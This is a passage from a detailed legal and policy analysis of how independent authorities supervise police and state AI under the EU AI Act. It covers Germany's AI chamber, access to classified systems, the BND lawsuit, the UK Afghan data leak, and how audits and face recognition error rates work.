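The most detailed version comes from *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Braun, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025), an opinion by researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin on the first draft of the law. It concludes cautiously that the rules "could" be partly incompatible with EU law. The law professor Philipp Hacker went further at a press briefing by the German Science Media Center. He said that the AI Act requires these areas to go to the data protection authorities,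 and that Germany risks infringement proceedings by knowingly ignoring this. His first claim is too strong, because Article 74(8) allows another authority under certain conditions. The chamber's legality depends on whether it meets those conditions.

The German federal government argues that a committee can be an authority. It reads the term broadly and sees no harm in housing an independent unit inside an existing body, as long as nobody can supervise the unit or give it instructions. This is plausible up to a point. In the Austrian case, the Court objected to the office's place in the Chancellery because Chancellery superiors could influence its staff, and because the commission supervised the Chancellery itself. The second objection applies less clearly to the Federal Network Agency, which does not run a police force. Braun and colleagues, however, doubt that the EU legislator had a unit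 inside another authority in mind when it wrote "any other authority", and the wording of Articles 41 to 44 does not settle the question.

The chamber's staff are more independent than its critics suggest. Article 42(5) requires the authority to choose its own staff and have sole direction of them, and the German act provides for sole direction. When employees return to their normal work, they still answer ultimately to the president and vice-presidents, so the ministry does not gain the direct control over their careers that the Chancellery had in Austria. The weak point is the position of the three members, who spend most of their time running the Federal Network Agency. The agency depends on ministries for its posts and money, and a ministry supervises part of its work. The members might avoid a conflict with the government over police software while negotiating with it about something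 else. In 2021 the Court found that German government regulations left the agency too little discretion in setting energy network tariffs (C-718/18).

The chamber's lack of a separate budget is harder to defend. Article 42(6) requires an authority to have a separate, public budget, which may be part of the national budget. The act's section on the chamber contains no budget. The bill's cost estimate combines the chamber's work with the agency's other market surveillance, and the money for the agency's AI work comes through the digital ministry's part of the federal budget. A member of parliament could not tell from this how much Germany spends on supervising AI in its federal police, or whether a government had cut the amount after a critical report.

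The objection about qualifications is also hard to answer. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, a statement to the Bundestag for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the use of algorithms, Sombetzki (2026) points out that the agency's leaders divide its subjects between them and that one vice-president is responsible only for energy. That person has a third of the votes on face recognition by the Federal Police. German law already requires qualifications for other posts. The head of the office that coordinates the EU's rules on online platforms must have expertise in digital services. The federal data protection commissioner must also have qualifications set by law, which Braun and colleagues suggest as a model.

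Sombetzki's objection to the appointment procedure is weaker. The agency's advisory board proposes candidates for its leadership, but the government makes the final decision, whereas the Bundestag elects the data protection commissioner. This gives the commissioner more democratic backing, although the government proposes that candidate too. Article 43 allows appointment by a government or a head of state, and the Bundesregierung relies on the Federal President's formal appointment of the agency's leaders. Its explanation of the chamber mentions their terms and rules on reappointment, but does not discuss when the government could dismiss them, the point on which Hungary lost its case.

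Braun and colleagues also object that the chamber would not take part in European cooperation under the Directive. This seems the least important defect, because the chamber does not apply the Directive but enforces the AI Act, which has its own forms of cooperation.

The budget and the qualifications are therefore the clearest breaches, and the Bundestag could correct both by adding a few sentences to the law. It is harder to say whether a committee can ever be completely independent when its members run a larger, partly supervised agency. This is doubtful because, under the Court's test, the mere risk of influence is enough to breach independence.

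### Expertise, uniform practice and conflicts of interest

The Bundesregierung had other reasons for passing over the data protection authorities. It argues that they focus on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, while the AI Act also aims to create uniform market rules and legal certainty. Martini and Botta likewise argue that the Federal Network Agency has experience of product safety and the federal data protection commissioner lacks it.

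Braun and colleagues reply that the AI Act ranks the protection of rights equally with innovation, and that Article 74(8) singles out the areas where rights are most at risk. They add that the commissioner does more than argue about rights, because the office also checks companies' procedures and data management. At the Science Media Center briefing, Hacker argued that police forces rarely develop leading AI systems, so supervising them is mainly about how they use a system and less about bringing products to market. Neither side has much evidence about how well supervisors perform, since none has yet enforced the high-risk rules for police AI.

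A second concern is that if the data protection commissioner supervised police AI and the Federal Network Agency most other AI, the two could interpret the same requirement differently. A company that sells the same face recognition software to an airport operator and to the Federal Police could then have to deal with both. But the German act already divides market surveillance among financial, media, product and state authorities, and relies on a coordination centre at the agency to keep their interpretations consistent. It is hard to see why the centre could not also coordinate with the data protection commissioner. The government also fears that several authorities would compete for scarce AI specialists, but the authorities could share experts without having a single employer for all of them.

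Martini and Botta see a possible conflict of interest for data protection authorities if they also supervise AI. AI supervisors are supposed to encourage innovation, for instance by running regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's guidance. An authority that has helped a company develop a product may find it awkward to prohibit the data use on which the product depends. Martini and Botta therefore recommend the Federal Network Agency if the government wants AI supervision to be mainly product and economic supervision, on the condition that the agency's independence is strengthened. In their comparison of four federal bodies, only the data protection commissioner is completely independent, while the Federal Network Agency is "partly" independent.

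The same conflict exists at the Federal Network Agency, and the final act makes it worse. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, the agency promotes AI innovation and advises public bodies on request about whether a system is high-risk. For this advice, it must make an agreement with the responsible ministry covering the costs and posts. The interior ministry could therefore pay for staff who advise the Federal Police that an analysis tool is not high-risk. If someone later complained about the tool, the chamber, whose members run the agency, would have to decide whether the agency's advice was correct. The act requires the agency to publish the main reasons for its advice, so outsiders can at least criticise it.

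Some of the chamber's technical advice may also come from the security sector. The coordination centre, which helps authorities with complex decisions, can draw on outside experts. According to the Bundesregierung, these include a planned unit for assessing algorithms at ZITiS, the office that develops technology for Germany's security agencies. Its specialists may know police software better than anyone else in government, but if the chamber relies on them to examine that software, it depends on an office that works for the police.

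Before the chamber takes measures against a public body, the ministry or other authority that supervises that body has a right to comment, though the comment is not binding. The chamber can normally skip this step in an emergency, but the act does not allow this for law enforcement authorities. If a Federal Police system were producing false matches every day, the chamber would still have to give the police's superiors a deadline to comment before ordering a correction, and the police would benefit from the delay.

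### When the finance ministry has to agree

Germany's supervision of AI used by federal tax authorities is not completely independent. The Federal Network Agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the AI Act against these authorities, and the ministry can take over the case. The Bundestag extended the requirement for agreement to the pension institution for public employees, an extension that was not in the government's bill.

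The federal government justifies the rule by citing the constitution, which protects the federal tax administration's control over its own affairs. The agency may still investigate on its own and needs the ministry only to enforce its findings. The transfer is meant to prevent a disagreement from leaving a possible breach of EU law unresolved. After the transfer, the finance ministry must act "independently, impartially and without bias" towards an authority that it directs. The government considers this compatible with Article 70, so on its reading the ordinary standard offers little protection.

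The rule would fail every part of the Court's test if it applied to police AI, since the ministry could directly influence the regulator's decision and even replace the regulator. The customs service falls under both regimes, depending on how it uses AI. If customs officers use AI to calculate duties, the finance ministry can influence the decision. If customs investigators use AI to assess suspects in a smuggling case, the system counts as law enforcement and the chamber is responsible. The ministry would have the right to comment on the chamber's measures beforehand, but not to approve them.

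### Dismissals at the US privacy board

The United States government recently removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether American counter-terrorism programmes, including those of the intelligence agencies, respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress created the board in 2004 as part of the president's office, and the president could dismiss its members at will. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after the White House edited the board's first report to Congress.

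Congress made the board an independent agency that year. It now has five seats with six-year terms. The Senate must confirm each nominee, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Congress deleted the provision that members serve at the president's pleasure, but did not specify when the president may dismiss them.

In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the three members chosen by the Democrats to resign and dismissed them when they did not. This left the board with one member, two short of a quorum, so it could no longer adopt reports or start new reviews. This also affected Europe, because the European Commission had cited the board's reviews as a safeguard when it approved transfers of personal data to American companies in 2023.

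Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington ruled that their dismissal was unlawful. Although the law did not expressly protect them, he inferred from the board's structure and purpose that the president could not dismiss them at will. A board cannot effectively review the executive if the executive can remove its members for any reason.

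The next day, in a separate case, the Supreme Court allowed the president to keep dismissed members of two labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order while the government appealed, so the two former members could not return to work even though they had won in the lower court.

The outcome of the litigation has little bearing on Europe, because American constitutional law gives the president far more control over officials than EU law gives a national government. The mechanism is still relevant, because the government only had to remove enough members, without changing the board's powers or overruling a report. It could do so because the law did not state the conditions for dismissal. Article 43(4) of the Directive sets such conditions, and the Hungarian ruling prevents a government from getting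 around them by reorganising the authority. Neither guarantees that the supervisor will be back at work in time. Each dismissal also matters more in a small body such as the German chamber, where two vacancies would leave one person to decide.

### Approving a system and supervising it later

Even without government interference, another conflict would remain, because the AI Act gives the same authority two roles. For most uses in Annex III, the provider itself assesses whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Martini and Botta write that the Act has no state inspectorate that tests every AI system before use. Biometric systems are the main exception to self-assessment. The provider of a face search product needs an outside assessment by a notified body if the official technical standards do not exist or it has not fully applied them. If it has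 fully applied them, it can choose between an outside assessment and its own.

Providers can normally pick any notified body. Under Article 43(1), however, if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority under Article 74(8) must act as the notified body. It examines the provider's documentation and quality management and, if the system passes, issues a certificate valid for up to four years. If the same authority later receives a complaint that the software confuses women's faces more often than the documentation claims, it may have to admit that its own assessment missed the problem in order to uphold the complaint.

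The safeguards in Articles 41 to 44 do not solve this problem of impartiality. The alternative, a commercial notified body, earns its fees from the providers it assesses and would learn more about police technology than governments want a private company to know. The authority has no financial interest in a favourable result, but it does have a reputation to protect.

In Germany, the federal government assumes that the Federal Network Agency takes on this role automatically, without needing recognition as a notified body. Other bodies that assess biometric systems must satisfy the national accreditation body, and the Federal Office for Information Security currently decides on their recognition. The exemption means that nobody checks the agency's competence as an assessor in advance, but it also protects the agency's independence. The Federal Office for Information Security falls under the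 interior ministry, and Martini and Botta conclude that it lacks the independence that the AI Act requires. If it could withdraw the agency's recognition, the ministry responsible for the Federal Police would have some influence over the body that assesses the police's software.

The government's explanation names the agency as the notified body, but the role should fall to the chamber, because Article 43(1) assigns it to the authority under Article 74(8) and the rest of the agency does not claim complete independence. For the police forces of the Länder, the role should fall to the authorities that state law makes responsible, so a company that sells one face search product to several forces could have more than one assessor.

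An authority can reduce the conflict between assessing software and handling later complaints about it by assigning different staff to each task. In the German chamber, the same three members would still decide on both. A data protection authority with a single head would have the same difficulty, and after certifying the software it would also have to judge whether data protection law allows the police to use it. In Germany, that question remains with a data protection authority that had no part in the approval.

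## Access to classified and sensitive systems

An independent authority still needs access to the systems it supervises, and that access can be partial. A police force may hand over a leaflet about its face search system but withhold the test results, or let an inspector read the manual but not the search history. Greater access brings an examiner closer to the working system, and usually closer to information that the police or the supplier wants to protect.

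### The ladder of access

| Rung | What an examiner can establish | Main rule for police AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | That the system exists, who supplies it and what it is for | Most police, migration and border entries in the EU register are closed to the public |
| Technical documentation | How the provider designed the system, and which limits and error rates it admits | AI Act, Article 74(12) |
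| Training and test data | Whether the error rates come from people and pictures like those in police work | AI Act, Article 74(12) |
| Usage logs | Who ran which search, when, and with what result | AI Act, Article 26; Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 |
| Running the system | What the installed version does with inputs the examiner chooses | General product inspection powers |
| Source code | How the software carries out steps that tests cannot explain | AI Act, Article 74(13) |

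Suppose the police arrest a man because a face search wrongly listed him as a candidate, and he complains to the oversight authority. The documentation gives the software's error rate at a certain threshold, the similarity score below which it discards candidates. The test data show whether the provider measured that rate on passport photos or on blurred stills like the one in this case. The authority might learn from the logs that the officer lowered the threshold and picked the ninth candidate on the list. It can also run the installed software on the same image to check whether the man appears again. It would need the source code if the result still made no sense, for instance because an undocumented step sharpened the picture before the comparison.

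An examiner does not have to work through the levels of access in order. In this example, the examiner could settle the complaint from the logs before anyone opened the test data. But the logs would not show that the software performs worse on older women in every force that bought it.

### Documentation, data and source code

Article 74(12) obliges providers of high-risk systems to give the market surveillance authority full access to their documentation and data sets, as far as the authority needs them for its tasks. The data sets include those used to train the system, to adjust it (validation data) and to test it. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider can grant this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer query another, where that is appropriate and secure. The authority could then query a collection of faces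 on the provider's servers without receiving a copy. This protects the people in the pictures, but the provider controls what the interface returns, and an authority that distrusts an answer will want to see the data directly.

Authorities cannot do much with this right until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. It also binds only providers. If a police force uses a system it bought, the authority can approach the force under the general product inspection rules, which Article 74(1) extends to everyone with duties under the AI Act, including deployers. Article 74(5) allows the authority to conduct some of these inspections remotely.

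The police hold most of the logs. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must keep the high-risk system logs they control for at least six months. Someone who learns of a false match only at trial may find that the force has already deleted the log, unless national law requires it to keep logs for longer. The Law Enforcement Directive separately requires police systems to record when someone consults or discloses personal data and, as far as possible, who did so. The data protection authority can demand these records, so it can already ask who searched for a face.

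Source code has stricter conditions. Under Article 74(13), the authority has to give reasons for its request, and two conditions must both be met:

- The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the technical requirements for high-risk systems.
- Tests, audits and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation are exhausted or have proved insufficient.

A provider that wants to keep its code secret can argue that the authority stopped testing too early. Article 74(13) also allows access to source code only to check the technical requirements, so an authority investigating a banned practice, such as predicting crimes solely from profiling, could not rely on it. The authority would have to use the general inspection rules, which allow access to embedded software where an authority needs it to check compliance.

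Source code only partly explains how a machine learning system behaves, because its behaviour depends mainly on its parameters, the numbers set during training. Article 74 of the Act does not mention parameters. Annex VII does, but it covers the assessment before a system is used, when a notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means have failed. An authority that assesses a face search product for the police may therefore have a clearer right to examine the model before approval than when someone complains about the product after it is in use.

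For the systems it supervises itself, the AI Office has the same rights and stronger means of enforcing them. Under the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, it can ask a company for information informally, without obliging it to reply, or require the information by a binding decision. If a company ignores such a decision or refuses an inspection, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also order a company to keep documents that might otherwise disappear.

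### Documents on police premises

Some police forces develop their own systems. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of a high-risk biometric, law enforcement or migration system, Article 78(3) requires the technical documentation to stay on its premises (RGPD, *Article 78*). The market surveillance authority must be able to consult it immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may access the original or the copy.

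The rule does not allow the police to refuse access, and "immediately" is a strict deadline. It does not cover systems the police buy, whose documentation the supplier holds, although national secrecy law may still protect parts of that documentation. For systems the police develop themselves, the number of staff with security clearance limits what the oversight authority can do. If it has two cleared lawyers and no cleared engineer, it can read the test report but not judge it.

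The AI Act does not define the appropriate level of clearance, so the required level depends on national rules for classifying documents. A police force that wrote the documentation may also classify it. If it marks its error statistics "secret" when a lower classification would be enough, fewer inspectors can read them.

Article 78(2) also limits the authority, which may request only strictly necessary data, must store them securely and must delete them once it no longer needs them. Deletion is sensible for pictures of suspects, but an authority that deletes the test data for one version of a product may later be unable to check whether a new version performs worse.

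### Sensitive operational data

Article 78(3) of the AI Act excludes sensitive operational data from the confidential exchange of information between national authorities, and between these authorities and the Commission. The Act defines these as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. If the Spanish authority finds that a face search product often fails, it can warn its Dutch counterpart, but it cannot send the case files in which the product failed. If disclosing what it learned would endanger public and national security interests, the Dutch authority must first consult the Spanish authority and the police force that uses the system.

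The police can leave sensitive operational data out of the records of retrospective face searches that they must show their supervisory authorities under Article 26(10). Under the same article, this does not affect data protection authorities' powers under the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 47 of the Directive requires member states to let data protection authorities obtain all the personal data that the police process and all the information the authorities need for their tasks.

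Access therefore depends on who holds the role under Article 74(8). A data protection authority in that role can use both laws to see the entire record of a search. In Germany, the AI chamber may receive a redacted version, while the data protection commissioner can demand the complete one.

### Requests from other rights bodies

Equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities without the Article 74(8) role may also need to examine a police system. Article 77 gives national public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights the right to access material created or kept under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the article in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording together.

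Under the old wording, such a body had its own right to the documentation of a system listed in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it has to request the material through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The new right covers "any information or documentation" and no longer mentions Annex III. The material must be in machine-readable form.

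An equality body thus gains access to more material but loses its direct route to it. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, however, rights bodies keep any existing power to request information directly from companies and public authorities. The change therefore has little effect on a data protection authority, which can still request information directly from the police under data protection law. An equality body with weak powers under national law depends on the market surveillance authority, which need not be independent for benefit systems.

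Article 77(3) is useful to bodies without their own technical staff. If the documentation does not show whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can submit a reasoned request for a technical test, which the market surveillance authority must organise within a reasonable time and with their close involvement. An equality body could, for example, request a test of whether a risk score for asylum applicants treats women differently.

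It is unclear how the clearance rule applies to equality bodies. Article 78(3) allows only cleared "staff of the market surveillance authority" to see the documentation of systems that the police provide themselves. Read literally, it excludes an equality body even if its staff have clearance. The rule may be meant only to keep out uncleared inspectors, but no court has decided this.

### Who grants clearance

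In most countries, the state that a regulator inspects also decides, or helps decide, who may see its classified information. A government can therefore delay an inspection without prohibiting it, by taking a year to grant the inspector security clearance.

In the United Kingdom, access to the most secret material normally requires developed vetting, a check of a person's finances, relationships and past. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Senior Civil Servants* (2025), the decision can be made by the government's vetting service, the department or police force that needs the person cleared, or another authority acting for several departments. In Germany, the employing authority decides on the clearance, but the domestic intelligence service carries out the checks. The federal data protection commissioner supervises that service.

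Governments have good reason to vet regulators' staff, who are as vulnerable to bribery and blackmail as anyone else with access to secrets. But a ministry that can block clearance for an engineer the regulator has hired to examine police software influences the regulator's choice of staff, which Article 42(5) of the Law Enforcement Directive protects. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this, although its concern about indirect influence in the Austrian case would be relevant.

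Independent appeals could reduce the risk. In Belgium, a body affiliated with the intelligence oversight committee hears complaints about clearance and can make binding decisions, according to *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries* by the EOS Committee, Norway's intelligence oversight body. The British tribunal for surveillance complaints also hears clearance cases, but the overview mentions this only for members of the intelligence and security services. An appeal limited to them would not help a regulator's inspector.

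### Information from foreign partners

Security clearance may not be enough to give an oversight body access to information that came from abroad. Intelligence services usually share information under the third-party rule, which bars the recipient from passing it on without the sender's consent. If the recipient's own oversight body counts as a third party, the foreign service decides whether that body can see the information.

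According to the EOS Committee, the French commission that oversees surveillance cannot see information that French intelligence services obtained from abroad, unlike many other specialised oversight bodies. Suppose a face search flags a traveller because a foreign partner service put her on a watchlist. An examiner without access to foreign material could check whether the software matched the right face, but not whether she belonged on the list.

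Governments can solve this by agreeing with their partners to treat the oversight body as part of the receiving side. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly ruled in 2020 that the third-party rule must not obstruct oversight of the foreign intelligence service. The Independent Control Council, which Germany set up after that ruling, can see everything in the service's systems and also oversees its cooperation with foreign services.

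### The German commissioner's lawsuit

The German data protection commissioner's dispute with the foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), shows that a right of access can be of little use if nobody can enforce it. The dispute concerned hacking, not AI. The BND may hack computer systems that foreigners use abroad if its president orders it. Until 2023, it stored the personal data it obtained this way in a file that the court calls "S.".

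In December 2023 and January 2024 the commissioner at the time, Ulrich Kelber, asked to see the president's orders behind that file. The BND refused, arguing among other things that only the Independent Control Council could review them. In March 2024 Kelber objected formally to the Federal Chancellery, which is responsible for the BND. The Chancellery rejected the objection three weeks later. When Kelber sued in May 2024, he called the documents absolutely necessary for the inspection, according to a press release from his office (BfDI, 2024). Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider succeeded him in September and continued the case.

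The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 4 March 2026 that the commissioner could not sue at all. Its judgment, *Klage der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit gegen den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (BVerwG, 2026), rejected her arguments one by one:

- She argued that she was independent and that nobody above both her and the BND could settle the dispute. The court replied that this did not give her a right to sue.
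- She argued that the law limited her to a formal objection only at the end of an inspection, not while she was still gathering evidence. The court held that the limit applied throughout.
- She argued that people who never learn that a service has hacked them depend on effective supervision. The court accepted that supervision matters greatly here, but said that only the legislature could create a right to sue.

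The court relied heavily on a comparison with other laws. The federal audit office can issue a binding order when a public body withholds documents. The law on the Federal Criminal Police Office gives the commissioner powers that she can enforce directly. The legislature gave her no such powers over the BND and deliberately limited her to objections and warnings.

The court therefore did not decide whether the BND had to show the orders, or where the Independent Control Council's remit ends and the commissioner's begins. It also rejected her alternative request to declare the refusal unlawful. According to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*, Specht-Riemenschneider fears "control-free zones" in the intelligence services and has asked the legislature for a way to take such disputes to court.

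Her fear is partly justified. The Independent Control Council can see the orders, so they do not escape oversight altogether. But it reports to a parliamentary panel and has no duty to inform the public, and a commissioner who checks the data in a file without seeing the orders behind it cannot tell whether the BND was allowed to collect that data. Oversight of police AI is stronger, because the Law Enforcement Directive requires supervisory authorities to have effective investigative powers and the German law on the Federal Criminal Police Office allows the commissioner to act. If the BND used the same analysis platform as the police, the commissioner could compel the police to cooperate but not the BND.

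### Data protection authorities and intelligence services elsewhere

Unusually, the German commissioner has a broad right to inspect the intelligence services but cannot force them to cooperate. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions and member states, has grouped data protection authorities by whether they have full, limited or no powers over intelligence services.

The limits on data protection authorities' oversight of intelligence and security services vary by country. According to the EOS Committee's overview, the German data protection commissioner has the country's broadest mandate to check the services' data protection after the fact, and the services must consult the commissioner before they start using a new system. The Danish authority oversees the creation of databases and information security, while the French CNIL has only a limited role. In Switzerland,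 which is outside the EU, the data protection commissioner handles complaints against the services, and another body carries out the regular inspections.

Specialised oversight bodies often have greater access. The Danish and Dutch bodies, for example, have direct access to the intelligence services' systems. A data protection authority that encounters a secret system in a police investigation may therefore depend on a specialised body, if the law allows them to share information.

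### The Afghan data leak

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, could have investigated a top-secret case but decided not to. In February 2022, someone at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted outside contact. The sender meant to share a small amount of data, but the file contained some 33,000 lines, most of them hidden, about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many of them feared the Taliban. Erdos (2025), in *How Exposed?*, puts the number of people at risk at almost 100,000, including up to 25,000 applicants and their relatives.

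The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, after part of the list appeared on social media, and told the ICO within 72 hours. A court then issued a super-injunction, which barred people from revealing even that the order existed. It remained in force until July 2025.

During that time, ICO staff travelled from Cheshire to London for oral briefings, at which they took no notes because of the secrecy rules. In June 2024, a senior ICO official decided not to open a formal investigation, but nobody recorded the decision until the super-injunction ended. The ICO (2025) later told Parliament that the ministry's handling restrictions had limited its note-taking. The ministry had therefore influenced what evidence its regulator could keep.

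The number of ICO staff who had clearance is not public. In a letter to MPs, *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (ICO, 2025), Commissioner John Edwards wrote of "a very limited number" of cleared staff working on the case. Three months later, in *Oral evidence* (2025) to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he said the office did not have enough people with developed vetting. The intelligence community had warned him of this in about 2022, but staff had left and the office had not kept up. He took responsibility for the shortage and said he was correcting it.

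It is less clear whether the shortage changed the outcome. The July letter gives the secrecy of the material and the lack of cleared staff as reasons for following the ministry's own investigation. In October, Edwards told MPs that his office would not have investigated even with plenty of cleared staff. He said an investigation could have found nothing new and that his office preferred to raise standards by working with the government. The BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports that ICO employees questioned the decision not to investigate in internal emails and discussed the risk to the office's reputation. The ICO had fined the same ministry £350,000 for a much smaller Afghan leak.

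At the hearing, the MP Kit Malthouse objected that the ICO had relied on what the ministry told it. Edwards answered that every investigation consists of questions and answers, and that he could have demanded documents or inspected premises if he had later found that the ministry had misled him. This defence has some force for a spreadsheet, because once the ministry knew who had sent the file and what was in it, there was little left to discover. It would be much weaker for a face search. A police force may not know how often its software is wrong, so even if its officials answer honestly, somebody has to examine the data or run the system to find out.

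Without notes, nobody outside the two organisations could check whether the ICO had asked the right questions. Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* reports that Parliament's Defence Committee criticised weak accountability in the ministry before the leak and "displaced democratic accountability" afterwards.

### Reasons for restricting access

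Much of the case for secrecy concerns disclosure to the public. If a police force published the threshold of its face search or the disguises that defeat it, criminals could use the information. Courts have often accepted that intelligence services may keep such details secret. In *Presserechtlicher Anspruch auf Auskunft zu Nutzung einer Spionagesoftware* (BVerwG, 2024), the German Federal Administrative Court dismissed a journalist's claim for information on the BND's use of the spyware Pegasus.

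Courts can order an intelligence service to release part of what it withholds. In *Gesichtserkennung* (2026), Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) announced that the Swiss intelligence service had to release some chapters of a document on face recognition software. The association Digitale Gesellschaft had asked for two documents. The court's file number dates from 2022, so even this partial access took years.

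The argument that disclosure would help criminals is much weaker when the inspector has clearance and a legal duty of confidentiality. Article 78 already allows the police to keep the documentation of their own systems on their premises. They could also give the inspector a room and an offline computer.

Every additional copy of a secret file can also leak. The Afghan case shows how dangerous a leak can be, although the ministry, not the regulator, leaked the spreadsheet. A regulator that stores secret files needs secure rooms, separate computers and vetted staff, which a small authority may not be able to afford. This is a good reason to examine the most sensitive data on police premises. Inspectors must still be able to keep a record of what they saw, even if that record stays in a safe there.

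Services also warn that foreign partners will share less information if oversight bodies can read it. The EOS Committee's overview weakens this argument, because it describes the French restriction as an exception among specialised bodies. Yet partners that hold something back rarely say so, and the evidence cannot rule out some loss. A government that relies on this argument could at least ask the partner for consent before refusing its own oversight body access.

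Regulators sometimes seek access at a bad time. Edwards told MPs that an early investigation could have hindered the ministry while it was trying to protect people whose lives were in danger. That can justify a delay of weeks, but it is a less convincing reason for the ICO's decision, ten months later, not to investigate.

The BND argued that another body was already responsible. It does take time to answer two inspectors who ask for the same file, and a service should be able to object that one of them has exceeded its remit. But it should not make the final decision on its own objection. In the United States, the inspectors general who examine the intelligence agencies can normally see everything. According to the EOS Committee, agency heads and some ministers can withhold particularly sensitive material, but the intelligence committees in Congress are then told of the refusal. Germany's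 audit office can go further and order a public body to hand over its documents, and the body can then challenge the order in court.

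## What an audit of a state AI system consists of

An audit is a structured examination of a system and its use against stated criteria, based on evidence the auditor can check. The criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard or a checklist the auditor published beforehand. Without them, two examiners can disagree about whether the same face search passed. An examiner who has no evidence to check can only repeat what the police said, so the auditor's access to the system limits what an audit can establish.

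Because the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, auditors have worked under older law or with criteria they wrote themselves. Much of the published experience comes from the Netherlands and from the United Kingdom, whose data protection rules for the police have remained similar to the EU's since Brexit.

### Four examinations that share a name

Officials and journalists use the word "audit" for four different examinations:

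| Examination | Question | Main evidence | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does the law allow this use, and is it necessary and proportionate? | Statutes, court rulings, the force's policy | Police scan a peaceful protest without sufficient grounds |
| Documents | Does the force have the required assessments and rules, and are they up to date? | Impact assessments, manuals, training records | Two documents give different deletion dates for the same images |
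| Performance | How often does the system find the right people and flag the wrong ones? | Tests with people whose identity the tester knows | The software wrongly flags Black women more often than white men |
| Use | What do officers do with the result? | Logs, interviews, observation | Officers accept a candidate without comparing the faces |

Passing one examination is little evidence that a system would pass the others. Dutch inspectors found an example in the probation service, which uses risk software in some 44,000 cases a year. Judges rely on the resulting reports when they sentence people or consider early release. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), the service had swapped two formulas in a tool called Oxrec since 2018, using the formula for convicted people on suspects and vice versa. The tool also used old data on Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems. Neither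 a lawyer checking the legal basis nor someone reading a correct manual would have noticed the swap. An examiner has to compare the installed software's calculation with the intended one to find it.

### Purpose, legal basis and data

An audit of live face recognition involves all four examinations. Cameras on a police van compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, which contains pictures of people the police are looking for, and alert an officer if two faces are similar enough.

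An auditor starts with the system's purpose, because necessity and proportionality depend on who the police are looking for and where. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes watchlists of people who are wanted for crimes, missing or at risk of harm. The auditor would check whether the actual lists match that description, and whether the force could have found these people by less intrusive means.

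London's Metropolitan Police announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that a court had found its policy compatible with human rights law. The judgment does not settle whether officers follow the policy at each deployment. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, concluded that earlier British deployments might have infringed privacy rights, and cited South Wales Police's use of live face recognition at a peaceful protest.

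The auditor then examines the data, including where the watchlist pictures came from and whether the police may still keep them. Who is on the list also affects the errors, since a list with many young Black men gives the software more chances to confuse a passer-by with one of them. Essex Police does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, because it selects people using crime data and intelligence. Without demographic data, an auditor cannot tell whether a difference in alerts comes from the software or from the list. The ICO wants forces to test for both causes, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

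Some of the evidence in a force's files may come from the company that sold the software. The equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists US Department of Homeland Security test results that the supplier provided during procurement. The test may be sound, but an auditor should get the complete results from the tester and check that they are for the version the force uses.

### Error rates

An invented example shows how error rates work. Cameras scan one million faces, of which 100 belong to people on the watchlist. The system finds 90 per cent of them, which gives 90 correct alerts and 10 misses. It wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the other 999,900 faces, which gives about 100 wrong alerts. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore:

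90 ÷ (90 + 100) ≈ 47 per cent

The police could truthfully say that the system wrongly flags only one in 10,000 people who are not on the list, and a critic could truthfully say that more than half of its alerts are wrong. The share of alerts that are correct, 47 per cent here, also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If only 10 of them had walked past, the same software would have produced 9 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, and the share would have fallen to 8 per cent.

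Confusion between these two figures has shaped the British debate since University of Essex researchers observed six Metropolitan Police trials and found that only 8 of 42 matches were correct. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described the system as 81 per cent inaccurate, and the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. The 81 per cent is the share of alerts that were wrong, so it cannot be compared with an error rate per face scanned.

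An examiner who sees only the alerts can work out the 47 per cent but cannot count the 10 people the system missed. If a face's match score is below the threshold, the system deletes the face after a few seconds, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). To count the misses, testers have to send people whose identities they know past the cameras.

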